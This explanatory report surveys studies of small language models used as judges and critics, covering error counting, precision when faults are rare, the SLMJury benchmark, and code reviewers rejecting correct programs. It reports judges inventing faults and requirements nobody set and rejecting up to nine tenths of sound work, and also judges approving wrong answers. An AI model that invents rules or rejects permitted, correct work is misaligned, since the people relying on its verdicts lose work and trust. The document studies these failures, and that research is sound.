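# How reliable small language models are as judges and critics, and how often they report faults that do not exist

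## What judges and critics do, and how their errors are counted

Many organisations now use one language model to check text that another has produced. A judge is a model that gives a verdict or score on another system's output, a practice known as "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). A critic describes what is wrong with an output, and may also give a verdict. Judges mark answers in benchmark tests, screen chatbot conversations for broken rules, and supply the reward signal used to train new models. A judge can err by passing a faulty output, which is a miss, or by reporting a fault in an output that has none, which is a false alarm. How often it does either depends on the model, the task and the wording of the instructions. The reported rates also depend on how researchers count errors.

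### Why models grade models

Human review is slow and expensive. In OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors with a median of five years' experience in the programming language took around fifty minutes to review each example of code written by ChatGPT. Evaluations today can need tens of thousands of verdicts. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the medical summaries that Google's search engine generates, used 41,180 criteria and sent each one separately to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, argue that manual assessment cannot keep pace with the number of tests needed for reasonable coverage. At the image-sharing company Pinterest, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with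 ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, found that a model labelled posts about 15 times faster than a human-only process and at less than a tenth of the cost, with decisions of comparable quality.

Large models are also expensive at this scale. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) give the cost of N verdicts as N·(α·B_in + β·B), where B_in is the length of the text the judge reads, B is the length of what it writes, and α and β are the vendor's prices per unit of each. They argue that the total becomes a bottleneck above about ten thousand verdicts, especially when a training process calls the judge repeatedly. A small model costs less and can run on a single graphics processor on the user's own premises, so private data stays there and no vendor can change the model without notice.

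There is no agreed size limit for a small language model. Size is usually measured in parameters, the values a model learns in training. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) defines a small model by hardware, as one that runs acceptably fast on an ordinary consumer device. In 2025 that meant most models below 10 billion parameters. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, takes 1 to 12 billion as the practical range and calls models of 12 to 20 billion "upper" small ones. From here on, "small model" means one with up to about 14 billion parameters, the limit that Laddha and colleagues set. Vendors do not disclose the size of their cheapest models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, so this report calls those models "small-tier".

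### The forms of the task

In the simplest arrangement, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, calls this preference evaluation, and its result is a win rate. The term "false alarm" applies when the judge grades each answer separately, but it hardly applies to preference evaluation, because an answer can lose without being faulty.

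Grading is easiest when the judge has a reference answer. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions written by experts, OpenAI's model o3-mini compares each response with the known solution and allows for differences of form, such as a decimal in place of a fraction. The judge does not need to be able to solve the question. Without a reference, it has to work out what a right answer would be. Jin and Chen (2026) set this harder task in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* They gave models a program and a description of what it should do, and asked whether the program met the description. The models had no test cases or reference solution.

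Many outputs are neither right nor wrong as a whole, so evaluators write rubrics for them. Some rubrics ask for a mark on a scale. Laddha and colleagues, for example, had judges rate summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. A scale has no natural point at which an output becomes faulty, so evaluators have to choose one before counting errors. Laddha and colleagues set the threshold at 4 for one of their measures. Other rubrics list yes-or-no criteria. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that judges using such lists need not compare answers or calibrate a numerical scale. The rubrics in the study of Google's medical summaries had a median of 12 criteria per summary, some naming content the summary should include and others naming content it should leave out.

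Companies that put chatbots in front of customers can also use judges to check conversations against written rules. In the benchmark *CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the judge receives a dialogue and a guideline document. It must name the guideline that governs each turn by the company's agent and decide whether the agent broke it. Some guidelines hold throughout ("always show empathy"), some prescribe the steps of a procedure, and some apply only under a condition, such as the rule to transfer a customer who asks for a human.

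A free-text critique is the least constrained form of answer. The critics that McAleese and colleagues trained quote a passage from the output and comment on what is wrong with it, and one critique can contain several comments. Counting a critic's errors is laborious because a person has to decide whether each comment describes a real problem.

### The two-by-two table

The terms for these errors are borrowed from medical testing, where a test is positive when it indicates the disease. Here, "positive" means that the judge has flagged the output as faulty. Each output then falls into one of four cells. The numbers in the table come from an invented example in which a judge reads 1,000 outputs, 20 of them faulty, and flags 90% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones.

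| | Judge flags the output | Judge passes the output |
|---|---|---|
| Output is faulty (20) | true report: 18 | miss: 2 |
| Output is sound (980) | false alarm: 98 | correct pass: 882 |

Several papers use the opposite convention, so their error labels are easy to misread. Jin and Chen count a program as positive when the model accepts it, so their "false negative" is a correct program that the model rejects, which is a false alarm. *TinyV* (2025), which describes a small model that rescues correct answers from an over-strict checker, uses "false negative" in the same sense. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports 81 false negatives (false alarms) and 168 false positives (misses) for a model that checked 500 mathematics answers. Biskupski and Kleber, and Dobi and colleagues, use the same convention as the table.

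If a judge flags 18 of 20 faulty outputs and 98 of 980 sound ones, its recall (r), the share of faulty outputs it flags, is 0.90. Its false-alarm rate (f), the share of sound outputs it flags, is 0.10. Its precision, the share of its flags that point to a real fault, is 18 of 116, or 15.5%. Medical writers call recall "sensitivity" and 1 − f "specificity".

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, comes to 90% in the example. A judge that never flagged anything would reach 98%, which shows how little accuracy reveals when most outputs are sound. Balanced accuracy repairs this by averaging the judge's success on the two kinds of output:

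balanced accuracy = (r + (1 − f)) / 2

The judge in the table has a balanced accuracy of 0.90, and the silent judge has 0.50, the same as a coin flip. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend the measure for choosing between judges. They show that the difference a judge finds between two systems' fault rates is the true difference multiplied by r − f, known as Youden's J, and balanced accuracy is J on another scale.

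One case from Collot and colleagues shows that the choice of measure can change which judge ranks higher. On 1,000 outputs, 8.3% of which violated a policy, the first judge had a recall of 0.76 and a precision of 0.32, and the second had a recall of 0.57 and a precision of 0.41. The second judge had the higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85), but the first had the higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75). Collot and colleagues call the first judge better, which is right for their purpose of comparing systems. But it found 16 more violations while raising 64 more false alarms, and someone who has to read every report might well prefer the second.

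Where the standard of comparison is another rater's opinion, researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement two raters would reach if each flagged outputs at their own usual rate without looking at them. Kappa measures agreement relative to that level and is 0 at chance and 1 at perfect agreement. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of a medical benchmark, two physicians judged whether answers met 911 criteria and agreed on 75.6% of them. Chance would have given about 50%, so kappa was 0.512, roughly half of the possible improvement on chance. Kappa also depends on the share of outputs that are faulty. The judge in the table has a kappa of only 0.24 against the true labels, but with the same r and f, its kappa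 would be 0.80 if half of the outputs were faulty.

### Why rare faults ruin precision

Precision suffers from the same dependence, and the reason is simple arithmetic. Let p be the share of outputs that are faulty. True reports then make up a share r·p of all outputs, and false alarms a share f·(1 − p), which gives

precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

With r = 0.90, f = 0.10 and p = 0.02, the top of the fraction is 0.018 and the bottom is 0.116, so precision is about 16%. A person who follows up the reports will read more than six reports for every real fault. The same judge would have a precision of 90% if half of the outputs were faulty, 69% if one in five were, and less than 1% if one in a thousand were.

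Better recall does little to raise precision. A judge that caught all 20 faults in the example but flagged a tenth of the sound outputs would have a precision of 17%. If it caught only 18 but flagged 1% of the sound outputs, its precision would be 65%. Some violations are very rare at Pinterest, where Dobi and colleagues calculate that when one view in a thousand goes to violating content, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all reports false. They therefore tune their instructions to the labelling model to minimise false alarms while keeping recall at or above a set minimum.

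Test sets tend to hide the problem because they contain similar numbers of faulty and sound items. Biskupski and Kleber used balanced datasets of this kind to compare 37 models, and they scored the judges by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A model of up to 9 billion parameters needed an F1 of 0.85 to pass their first round. The judge in the table would pass with 0.90 on a balanced set, but it would score 0.26 on the stream in which 2% of outputs are faulty. Recall and the false-alarm rate change less between a test set and real use, provided that the faults are of similar difficulty in both.

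Precision also depends on which verdict is called positive. If a paper treated "passed as sound" as the positive verdict, the same judge would have a precision of 99.8% on the same 1,000 outputs, because 882 of the 884 outputs it passed were sound.

### Recovering the true fault rate

Although a judge with many false alarms is a poor guide to any single output, it can still serve to estimate how common faults are. The share of outputs it flags, the flag rate, is the bottom of the precision formula: r·p + f·(1 − p). Someone who knows r and f can solve this for p:

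true fault rate = (flag rate − f) / (r − f)

In the example, the judge flags 116 of 1,000 outputs, a raw fault rate of 11.6%. The correction gives (0.116 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.02, the true rate of 2%. It recovers only the overall rate and does not identify which 18 of the 116 flagged outputs are faulty.

Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for imperfect screening tests in epidemiology. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges, whose raw scores are often published as though they were the true values. The method estimates r and f from a small calibration set that both humans and the judge have labelled, then uses them to correct the judge's score on a larger test set that only the judge has labelled. Its confidence interval accounts for chance variation in both sets. In simulations, the interval around the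 raw score almost never contained the true value, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time, as it should.

Calibrating a judge requires human labels. Lee and colleagues consider a judge that flags 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and that passes 30% of the answers in the test set. Narrowing the interval to less than ten percentage points then takes about 200 calibration examples, however large the test set. They also compare this approach with using the same human labels on the test outputs directly, without a judge. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, none of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough to beat direct labelling. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the small-tier model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to do so.

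The correction is less reliable when faults are rare. Suppose that the false-alarm rate in the example comes from 100 sound outputs that people have checked. If the true rate is 10%, a sample of that size can easily give 7% or 13%, which would make the corrected fault rate 5.5% or minus 1.8%. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) faced this problem when searching police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, which occur in about one report in a thousand. At that frequency, the corrected count is meaningless unless there are almost no false alarms. The study therefore applied the correction only to reports picked out by a first screening stage, 78% of which did mention pregnancy. Pinterest's rule of thumb is to publish the raw rate until the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured level, and then to apply the correction.

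The judge must also do better than guessing. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states that recall, r, must exceed the false-alarm rate, f. When the two are equal, the formula divides by zero. As they approach each other, the formula magnifies any error in their estimates in proportion to 1/(r − f).

The calibration labels must also come from the same kind of data as the outputs under test. Lee and colleagues prove that the correction remains valid when the share of faulty outputs differs between the two sets, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. But those rates can change with the model being judged. Fiedler had Mistral Large judge two small models' answers to biology questions, and r − f was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B. When error rates measured on one model were applied to both, the corrected comparison ranked the wrong model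 as more accurate, with high confidence. Fiedler advises evaluators to report r − f separately for every model they compare, and to treat all estimates with caution when it is low. Evaluators are often less careful than this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a judge's error rates on 164 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers and applied them to 65,704 pairs. These included comparisons between two human reviewers, which the calibration set did not contain. The study calls the assumption that the error rates stay the same plausible but untested.

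*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined an automatic quality check on a chatbot that takes orders for a coffee brand. The check raised no alarm in 100 conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. No correction can recover the true fault rate from a flag rate of zero when the flag rate would have been zero however many faults there were. On a later set of 220 conversations, the judging model wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, but the developers had connected the final pass-or-fail signal only to crashes and a few fixed checks. Evaluators therefore need to decide which of a system's outputs counts as the judge's report before r or f can mean much.

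### Four kinds of unfounded complaint

The false-alarm rate combines very different kinds of objections. For example, a company might require that replies to customer complaints open with an apology and stay under 150 words. A 120-word reply that begins "We're sorry your parcel came late" is sound, but a judge could still object to it in four ways.

| Kind | What is wrong with the complaint | Example |
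|---|---|---|
| Fabricated evidence | It rests on a passage or an error that does not exist | "The reply blames the customer for the delay." (It does not.) |
| Invented rule | It applies a requirement that nobody set | "The reply fails to offer a voucher." |
| Over-strict reading | It stretches a real rule beyond what the rule demands | "'We're sorry' is not an apology, because the word 'apologise' is missing." |
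| Nitpick | It is true but too trivial to count as a fault | "There is a double space after the first sentence." |

"Invented fault" covers both fabricated evidence and invented rules, since both involve an untruth. Jin and Chen sorted the reasons that models gave for rejecting correct programs into finer categories, most of which fit the four used here. Their "imagined runtime" errors, crashes that the model predicts without grounds, are fabricated evidence. An "added requirement" is an invented rule, and an "overthought" edge case is usually an over-strict reading. They also use "nitpicks" for complaints about speed or style when the task mentioned neither. *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of false statements in scientific peer reviews, divides fabricated evidence into things made up outright and real findings that the reviewer has distorted or stretched.

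The four kinds differ in how easy they are to detect. A text search shows whether a quoted passage exists, and checking the rule book shows whether a rule exists. Recognising an over-strict reading requires someone who understands what the rule is for, and two competent people may disagree, as the physicians in *JHealthBench-L* did on about a quarter of the criteria. Any measured false-alarm rate therefore depends partly on what the human labellers counted as a fault. Nitpicks raise a similar difficulty, since convention determines when a blemish counts as a fault. McAleese and colleagues had their contractors rate each critique for hallucinated bugs and nitpicks separately from whether it had caught the real bug, because a single critique can do all three.

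## Sixteen small models grading answers: the SLMJury study

In June 2026 Laddha and colleagues tested 16 small models on the easiest form of judging, grading against an answer key. The models had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and came from four families: Meta's Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, and Microsoft's Phi-4. None had extra training as a judge. The best model gave the right verdict almost 90% of the time. The top three models' errors were mostly misses.

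### How the test worked

The study used 32,412 problems from eight benchmarks with definite answers. Three cover mathematics, with school word problems in GSM8K and GSM-Plus and competition problems in MATH. Two, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, are multiple-choice science tests. The other three test general reasoning. HellaSwag problems require finding the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, WinoGrande problems require working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and TruthfulQA questions cover popular misconceptions.

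Two "student" models, Qwen2.5-32B and the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, answered every problem, so each judge had 64,824 answers to grade in each configuration. The judge saw the question, the correct answer and the student's answer, and replied "correct" or "incorrect". A program determined whether each answer was actually correct by extracting the student's final answer and comparing it with the key.

The study tested the judges with two limits on response length, measured in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A judge could give only a one-word verdict within 10 tokens, but with 8,192 it reasoned step by step first. Three of the Phi-4 models always write out their reasoning, so the study tested them only with the higher limit.

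| Judge | Parameters (billions) | Accuracy, 10 tokens (%) | Accuracy, 8,192 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 43.2 | 65.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 86.8 | 83.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 73.9 | 79.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 | 77.7 | 76.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 77.5 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 | 67.9 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 | 84.1 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 87.6 | 87.8 |
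| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 89.0 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 | 89.5 | 87.9 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 | 88.2 | 87.6 |
| Phi-4-mini-Reasoning | 3.8 | – | 83.3 |
| Phi-4 | 14 | 89.6 | 87.2 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 14 | – | 88.2 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 14 | – | 88.8 |

### Size, family and the direction of the errors

Size matters a great deal among the smallest models but very little among the largest. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, came within 1.4 percentage points of Phi-4, which is almost four times as large. Model family can matter more than size. With ten tokens, Qwen3-1.7B beat Qwen2.5-7B by more than six points. The students' scores imply that about 68% of their answers were right, so a judge that approved every answer would have been about 68% accurate. Llama-3.2-1B was less accurate than that under both token limits, and Qwen3-0.6B only matched it with ten tokens.

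For the three best judges (Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B), 60 to 65% of the errors with ten tokens were wrong answers accepted as right, which Laddha and colleagues label "false positives". They do not give separate error rates for right and wrong answers, but the students' scores allow an estimate. Right answers outnumbered wrong ones by about two to one, so Phi-4 must have accepted about 20% of the wrong answers and rejected only 5 or 6% of the right ones. But if 95% of the answers were right, more than half of Phi-4's rejections would be false alarms.

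About 60% of Phi-4's errors came from HellaSwag, where its accuracy was 79.5%. Laddha and colleagues attribute this to the common sense the benchmark requires, but that is doubtful because the judge is given the correct letter and need not solve the problem. With the longer limit, six of the strongest judges, from 4 to 14 billion parameters, all scored between 79.2% and 79.7% on HellaSwag and between 87.3% and 88.0% on ARC-Easy. These similar scores may instead reflect errors by the program that extracts the students' answers. If it sometimes picks the wrong letter, a correct verdict will be counted as an error. Laddha and colleagues report that the program found an answer in over 99% of responses in most sets, but this does not show that it found the right one. If extraction errors are common, the best judges are more accurate than their scores in the table.

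### Short verdicts and long reasoning

Reasoning at length did not reliably make the judges better. On the mathematical benchmarks, 8 of the 13 judges tested both ways did better when limited to ten tokens. Phi-4's accuracy on GSM-Plus fell from 97.0% to 90.3% when it reasoned first, and Qwen2.5-3B's fell from 96.0% to 85.5%. Laddha and colleagues found that the errors Qwen2.5-3B made only when reasoning were concentrated in answers with partly correct working and a wrong final result. The model followed the student's steps, judged them plausible and failed to make the comparison it was supposed to make.

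On the general benchmarks, by contrast, 8 of the 13 did better with reasoning. The largest gain was Qwen3-4B's on WinoGrande, from 71.4% to 94.6%. Laddha and colleagues therefore recommend short verdicts where a judge can check the answer by matching a number or an expression. Short verdicts also cut the cost of the judge's output by a factor of up to about 800. The study tested only the two token limits, so its results do not show whether a limit of a few hundred tokens would combine the advantages of both.

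Reasoning had a much clearer advantage in an earlier comparison. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three Qwen3 models on RewardBench with their "thinking" mode on and off. The judge in this benchmark picks the better of two responses, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Thinking | Chat (%) | Hard chat (%) | Safety (%) | Reasoning (%) |
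|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | off | 64.0 | 44.5 | 47.8 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | on | 83.0 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 70.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | off | 86.5 | 46.6 | 71.6 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | on | 93.0 | 60.1 | 71.7 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | off | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | on | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 |

Thinking raised the 4B model's average by 10.5 points for less than twice the computation. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt raised it by only 4.5 points and took eight times the computation. When Jayarao and colleagues swapped the order of the two responses, the 4B model kept its verdict 91% of the time with thinking and 83% without. But the smallest model stayed below 50% on hard chat and safety with or without thinking, and they conclude that a model needs a minimum level of capability to judge reliably.

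The most likely reason the two studies differ is the answer key. In mathematics, Laddha and colleagues' judges could compare one result with another, whereas Jayarao and colleagues' judges had to work out for themselves which response was better. Another result from Jayarao and colleagues supports this explanation. When they gave the non-thinking 4B model a reference answer written by a stronger model, its reasoning score rose from 77.1% to 85.7%, almost half of the gain from thinking. On safety, a written rubric raised the same model's score to 95.3%, compared with 87.7% from thinking. Jayarao and colleagues explain that safety judgments apply a policy, and the rubric states that policy.

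### From mathematics to open-ended scoring

A judge that is good at grading mathematics may be poor at grading other subjects. Limited to ten tokens of output, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 95.9% on the mathematical benchmarks and 58.7% on the general ones, a drop of 37 points. For Phi-4, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, the drop was only 9 to 11 points. Laddha and colleagues suspect that Qwen 2.5's training leaned heavily on mathematics, though they did not test this. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B's drop shrank to about 14 points, so the model seems to have the necessary ability but cannot apply it in a one-word verdict.

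On two other benchmarks, the judges gave marks from 1 to 5. On SummEval, they rated 1,600 summaries that human experts had already marked. On MT-Bench, they rated 80 two-turn conversations, with the marks of two much larger models as the standard. Laddha and colleagues measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two raters put the items in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.

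Phi-4, the best judge of right and wrong answers, came ninth on MT-Bench with a correlation of 0.22. The related Phi-4-Reasoning, fifth in the grading test, came first with 0.57. Laddha and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of judging require different abilities, and that reasoning helps with judging overall quality even where it hurts a simple comparison. However, Phi-4 ranked first on SummEval, where the standard is human, with a correlation of 0.52. Larger models set the standard on MT-Bench, so Phi-4's ninth place there shows that its scores differ from theirs on 80 conversations, and people might not agree with the larger models.

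Even the best correlations are modest. On SummEval, the top judges' scores correlated most strongly with the experts' on coherence and least on fluency, where the correlation was about 0.4. On MT-Bench, accuracy can make a judge look better than it is. Qwen2.5-1.5B gave most conversations similar marks. It agreed with the larger models 70% of the time on whether a conversation deserved at least a 4, but its rank correlation with them was 0.02.

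### Panels and debates

A user could run several small judges and combine their verdicts. Three judges that each erred independently in 10% of cases would produce a wrong majority in only 2.8%. Laddha and colleagues tried all ten panels of three from their top five judges, and the best reached 89.61%, against 89.55% for Phi-4 alone. The strong judges mostly err on the same answers, so voting corrects few of their errors. Errors in the automatic key would also limit the gain, because a panel's correct verdict would be marked wrong wherever the key is wrong.

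Debate made the results worse. Laddha and colleagues had three judges give independent verdicts. If the judges disagreed, each read the others' arguments, criticised them and revised its own verdict, for up to five rounds. If there was still no consensus, the majority decided. Three copies of Qwen3-4B, set to different levels of randomness, scored 87.0%, compared with 87.8% for a single copy. A debate between Qwen3-4B and two weaker models scored only 84.5%. All seven debates that ran at the full length limit scored below their strongest member.

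The damage occurred when the judges initially disagreed. In 35 to 40% of those cases in the Qwen3-4B debate, a judge that had been right was swayed by the others' wrong arguments. Biskupski and Kleber saw a similar effect when they asked models to review their own first verdict and correct any mistakes. Nearly every combination of model and prompt got worse, and Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B declined the most.

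*JudgeBoard* (2025), by contrast, found that small judges working alone trailed large ones on mathematical and scientific reasoning, but closed much of the gap and sometimes overtook them when they reasoned together. Its method gives the judges different reasoning profiles, which may make their errors less alike. Laddha and colleagues limit their negative result to one debate protocol and to right-or-wrong verdicts, where the judges have little to exchange except their confidence. The two findings are therefore compatible, but a user cannot assume that adding small judges will help.

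### Where larger judges do better

Larger models have a clearer advantage when judging by custom criteria instead of an answer key. Biskupski and Kleber's eight tasks included spotting harmful advice, personal information and damage to a brand's reputation. Models with 32 billion parameters or more generally agreed well with the human labels, as did a few smaller ones, notably Qwen2.5 14B. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4o, reached an F1 of 0.96. Only one model with 8 billion parameters or fewer, Qwen2.5 7B, passed the first round. More detailed instructions helped most of the larger models but few of the small ones. The evidence is thin in places, since the eight datasets hold 534 items in total and one person labelled them all.

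A small judge may also reach the right verdict for a poor reason. When Biskupski and Kleber read a sample of explanations, they rated up to 98% of GPT-4o's as high quality, but only 80 to 86% of Qwen2.5 7B's. The smaller model's explanations were often too general or did not match the verdict. This may not matter much for a judge, but it is a serious weakness in a critic, because the explanation is what people use a critic for.

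Some cheap models judge answers to professional questions as well as expensive ones do. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,100 legal and financial questions with expert-written rubrics. On 101 of these tasks, two experts and three candidate judge models each decided which criteria the responses met. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.589. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts at 0.605 and its small-tier o4-mini at 0.603, while Anthropic's small-tier Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 0.535. Because o4-mini matched the larger GPT-4.1, price tier alone doesn't explain Haiku's lower score. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini as their judge because it was cheaper.

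### Why a repeatable judge need not be accurate

Small models give very consistent judgments when asked the same question several times. Biskupski and Kleber ran their 12 best judges five times over the same items, with randomness set to zero, and the runs agreed at least 95.5% of the time. Smaller models such as Gemma 2 9B were more consistent than GPT-4o. But repetition reveals only the errors that vary from run to run, so a judge that makes the same mistake every time will still pass this test.

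Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, measured the two properties separately. GPT-2, an old and very small model with 124 million parameters, produced 300 responses to 100 questions. Nine people marked each response from 0 to 100, and two judges running on a local computer marked each one three times with the same rubric.

| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses given the same mark all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
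| Correlation with the average human mark | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the human mark (points) | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average excess over the human mark (points) | +23.0 | +9.5 |

The more repeatable judge was less accurate. Disagreement among the human markers cannot explain this, because their marks correlated at 0.967 on average. Both judges were too generous, and most of Llama's error was in that direction. Subtracting 23 points from all of Llama's marks would correct the average, but the responses would still be in the wrong order. On the mathematical questions, its marks had a correlation of only 0.03 with the human marks, so they carried almost no information about quality. Agreement between the two judges did not guarantee accuracy, since their marks correlated more strongly with each other (0.53) than either judge's did with the human marks.

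### Judges that approve wrong answers

In simple grading, small judges tend to err towards approval. Older models and large models show the same tendency. *Judging the Judges* (2024) estimated how often a judge answers "correct" when it does not reach the right verdict on merit. An unbiased judge would score 0.5. GPT-4 scored 0.69, Llama-3.1-8B 0.82 and Mistral-7B 0.87. The exception was JudgeLM-7B, a fine-tuned judge, which scored 0.19.

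The most extreme figures come from *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), which named the tendency "agreeableness bias". Fourteen models wrote comments to help high-school students correct 366 faulty programs the students had written, and the same models then judged whether each comment was valid. The models included both flagship models and small-tier ones such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 3.5. Human experts had labelled the comments from six of the models and found about 7.5% of them invalid, because the advice was wrong or referred to code that did not exist.

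Most judges recognised more than 96% of the valid comments, a false-alarm rate below 4%, but fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Overall accuracy obscures this failure because 92.5% of the comments were valid, so a judge that approved every comment would be right that often. A judge that recognised exactly 96% of the valid comments and 25% of the invalid ones would be right 91% of the time, and about two thirds of the comments it rejected would be valid.

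A simple majority vote of the 14 judges caught only 19% of the invalid comments. Jain and colleagues also tried a "minority veto", which rejects a comment when any four judges object, and it caught 31%. About a quarter of the invalid comments were missed by every judge. The strictest judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 53.5% but also rejected about 16% of the valid comments. A statistical correction worked much better for estimating how often each model's comments were valid. With human labels for five of the models, it predicted the share of valid comments for the sixth to within 1.2 percentage points.

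Judges seem to become more lenient as checking gets harder. Phi-4, with an answer key, accepted about a fifth of the wrong answers. In *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* (2026), models judged whether programs were correct, and the best small judge, Qwen Coder 3B, accepted 36% of the wrong ones. Jain and colleagues' judges, which had to understand a student's mistake as well as the advice about it, accepted more than 75% of the invalid comments. The tasks and models differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. False alarms also persist on harder tasks. Qwen Coder 3B rejected 22% of the correct programs, about four times Phi-4's rate. The small-tier GPT-4.1-mini did better on both counts, accepting 23% of the wrong programs and rejecting 16% of the correct ones.

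The instructions can also reverse the direction of the errors. Laddha and colleagues gave five of their judges different personas. Llama-3.1-8B, told to be a supportive teacher who gives partial credit, began to accept wrong answers with plausible working, and its accuracy with ten tokens fell from 86.8% to 76.6%. Phi-4-mini, told to be a highly critical academic reviewer, began to reject right answers, and its accuracy with the longer limit fell from 87.6% to 75.7%. With only ten tokens, the same persona lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy by little more than one point, because the model had no room to reason its way out of a correct verdict. The personas barely affected the best judges. Qwen3-14B's accuracy with ten tokens varied by less than 0.1 points across six personas.

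A prompt can have this effect without demanding strictness. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 made 13 errors in about 250 verdicts with the basic prompt, of which 9 were lenient and 4 were false alarms. With a longer prompt it made 17 errors, of which 5 were lenient and 12 were false alarms. The much more capable DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 1 error to 44, and 39 of those were false alarms.

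## Correct programs rejected: reviewing code against its requirements

Small judges that have an answer key err mostly by approving wrong answers. A code reviewer usually has no key, only the program and a description of what it should do. Jin and Chen found that judges in that situation made the opposite error, rejecting 22.5% to 91.9% of correct programs, depending on the model, prompt and benchmark. Asking the judges to repair the code made this error more common.

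### The experiment

The tasks came from three public collections of Python problems. HumanEval has 164 problems with hand-written descriptions. MBPP ("Mostly Basic Programming Problems") has short tasks for beginners, and Jin and Chen used just over 500 of them. QuixBugs has 40 classic algorithms. Each task had a reference solution and a buggy version, so the experiment measured both false alarms and misses.

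Three of the judges were commercial models that newer versions have since replaced: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other two were Llama-3.1-8B, the only small model in the study, and Mistral-Small-3.1, which has 24 billion parameters. None of the five could run the code.

Each judge was tested with three prompts. The shortest asked whether the code met the requirement and allowed only "yes" or "no". The second asked for the same verdict followed by a brief explanation. The full prompt told the model that it was a senior software engineer specialising in code review and should ignore indentation errors and missing type hints. It asked for a yes or no first and, if the answer was no, then for an explanation citing particular lines and for a corrected program.

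The table gives the results on MBPP.

| Judge | False alarms, verdict only (%) | False alarms, with explanation (%) | False alarms, full prompt (%) | Misses, verdict only (%) | Misses, with explanation (%) | Misses, full prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9 | 74.1 | 87.9 | 3.7 | 0.0 | about 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5 | 55.7 | 62.3 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7 | 35.1 | 39.6 | 10.3 | 11.1 | 7.7 |
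| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.7 | 91.9 | 88.2 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 60.9 | 47.8 | 74.3 | 5.3 | 7.1 | 4.3 |

Llama-3.1-8B rejected three quarters of the correct programs with the shortest prompt and more than nine tenths when the prompt asked for an explanation. It also rejected nearly all the buggy programs, so its verdicts carried little information. If one program in ten were buggy, only about 11% of its rejections with the explanation prompt would be correct, compared with 10% if programs were rejected at random.

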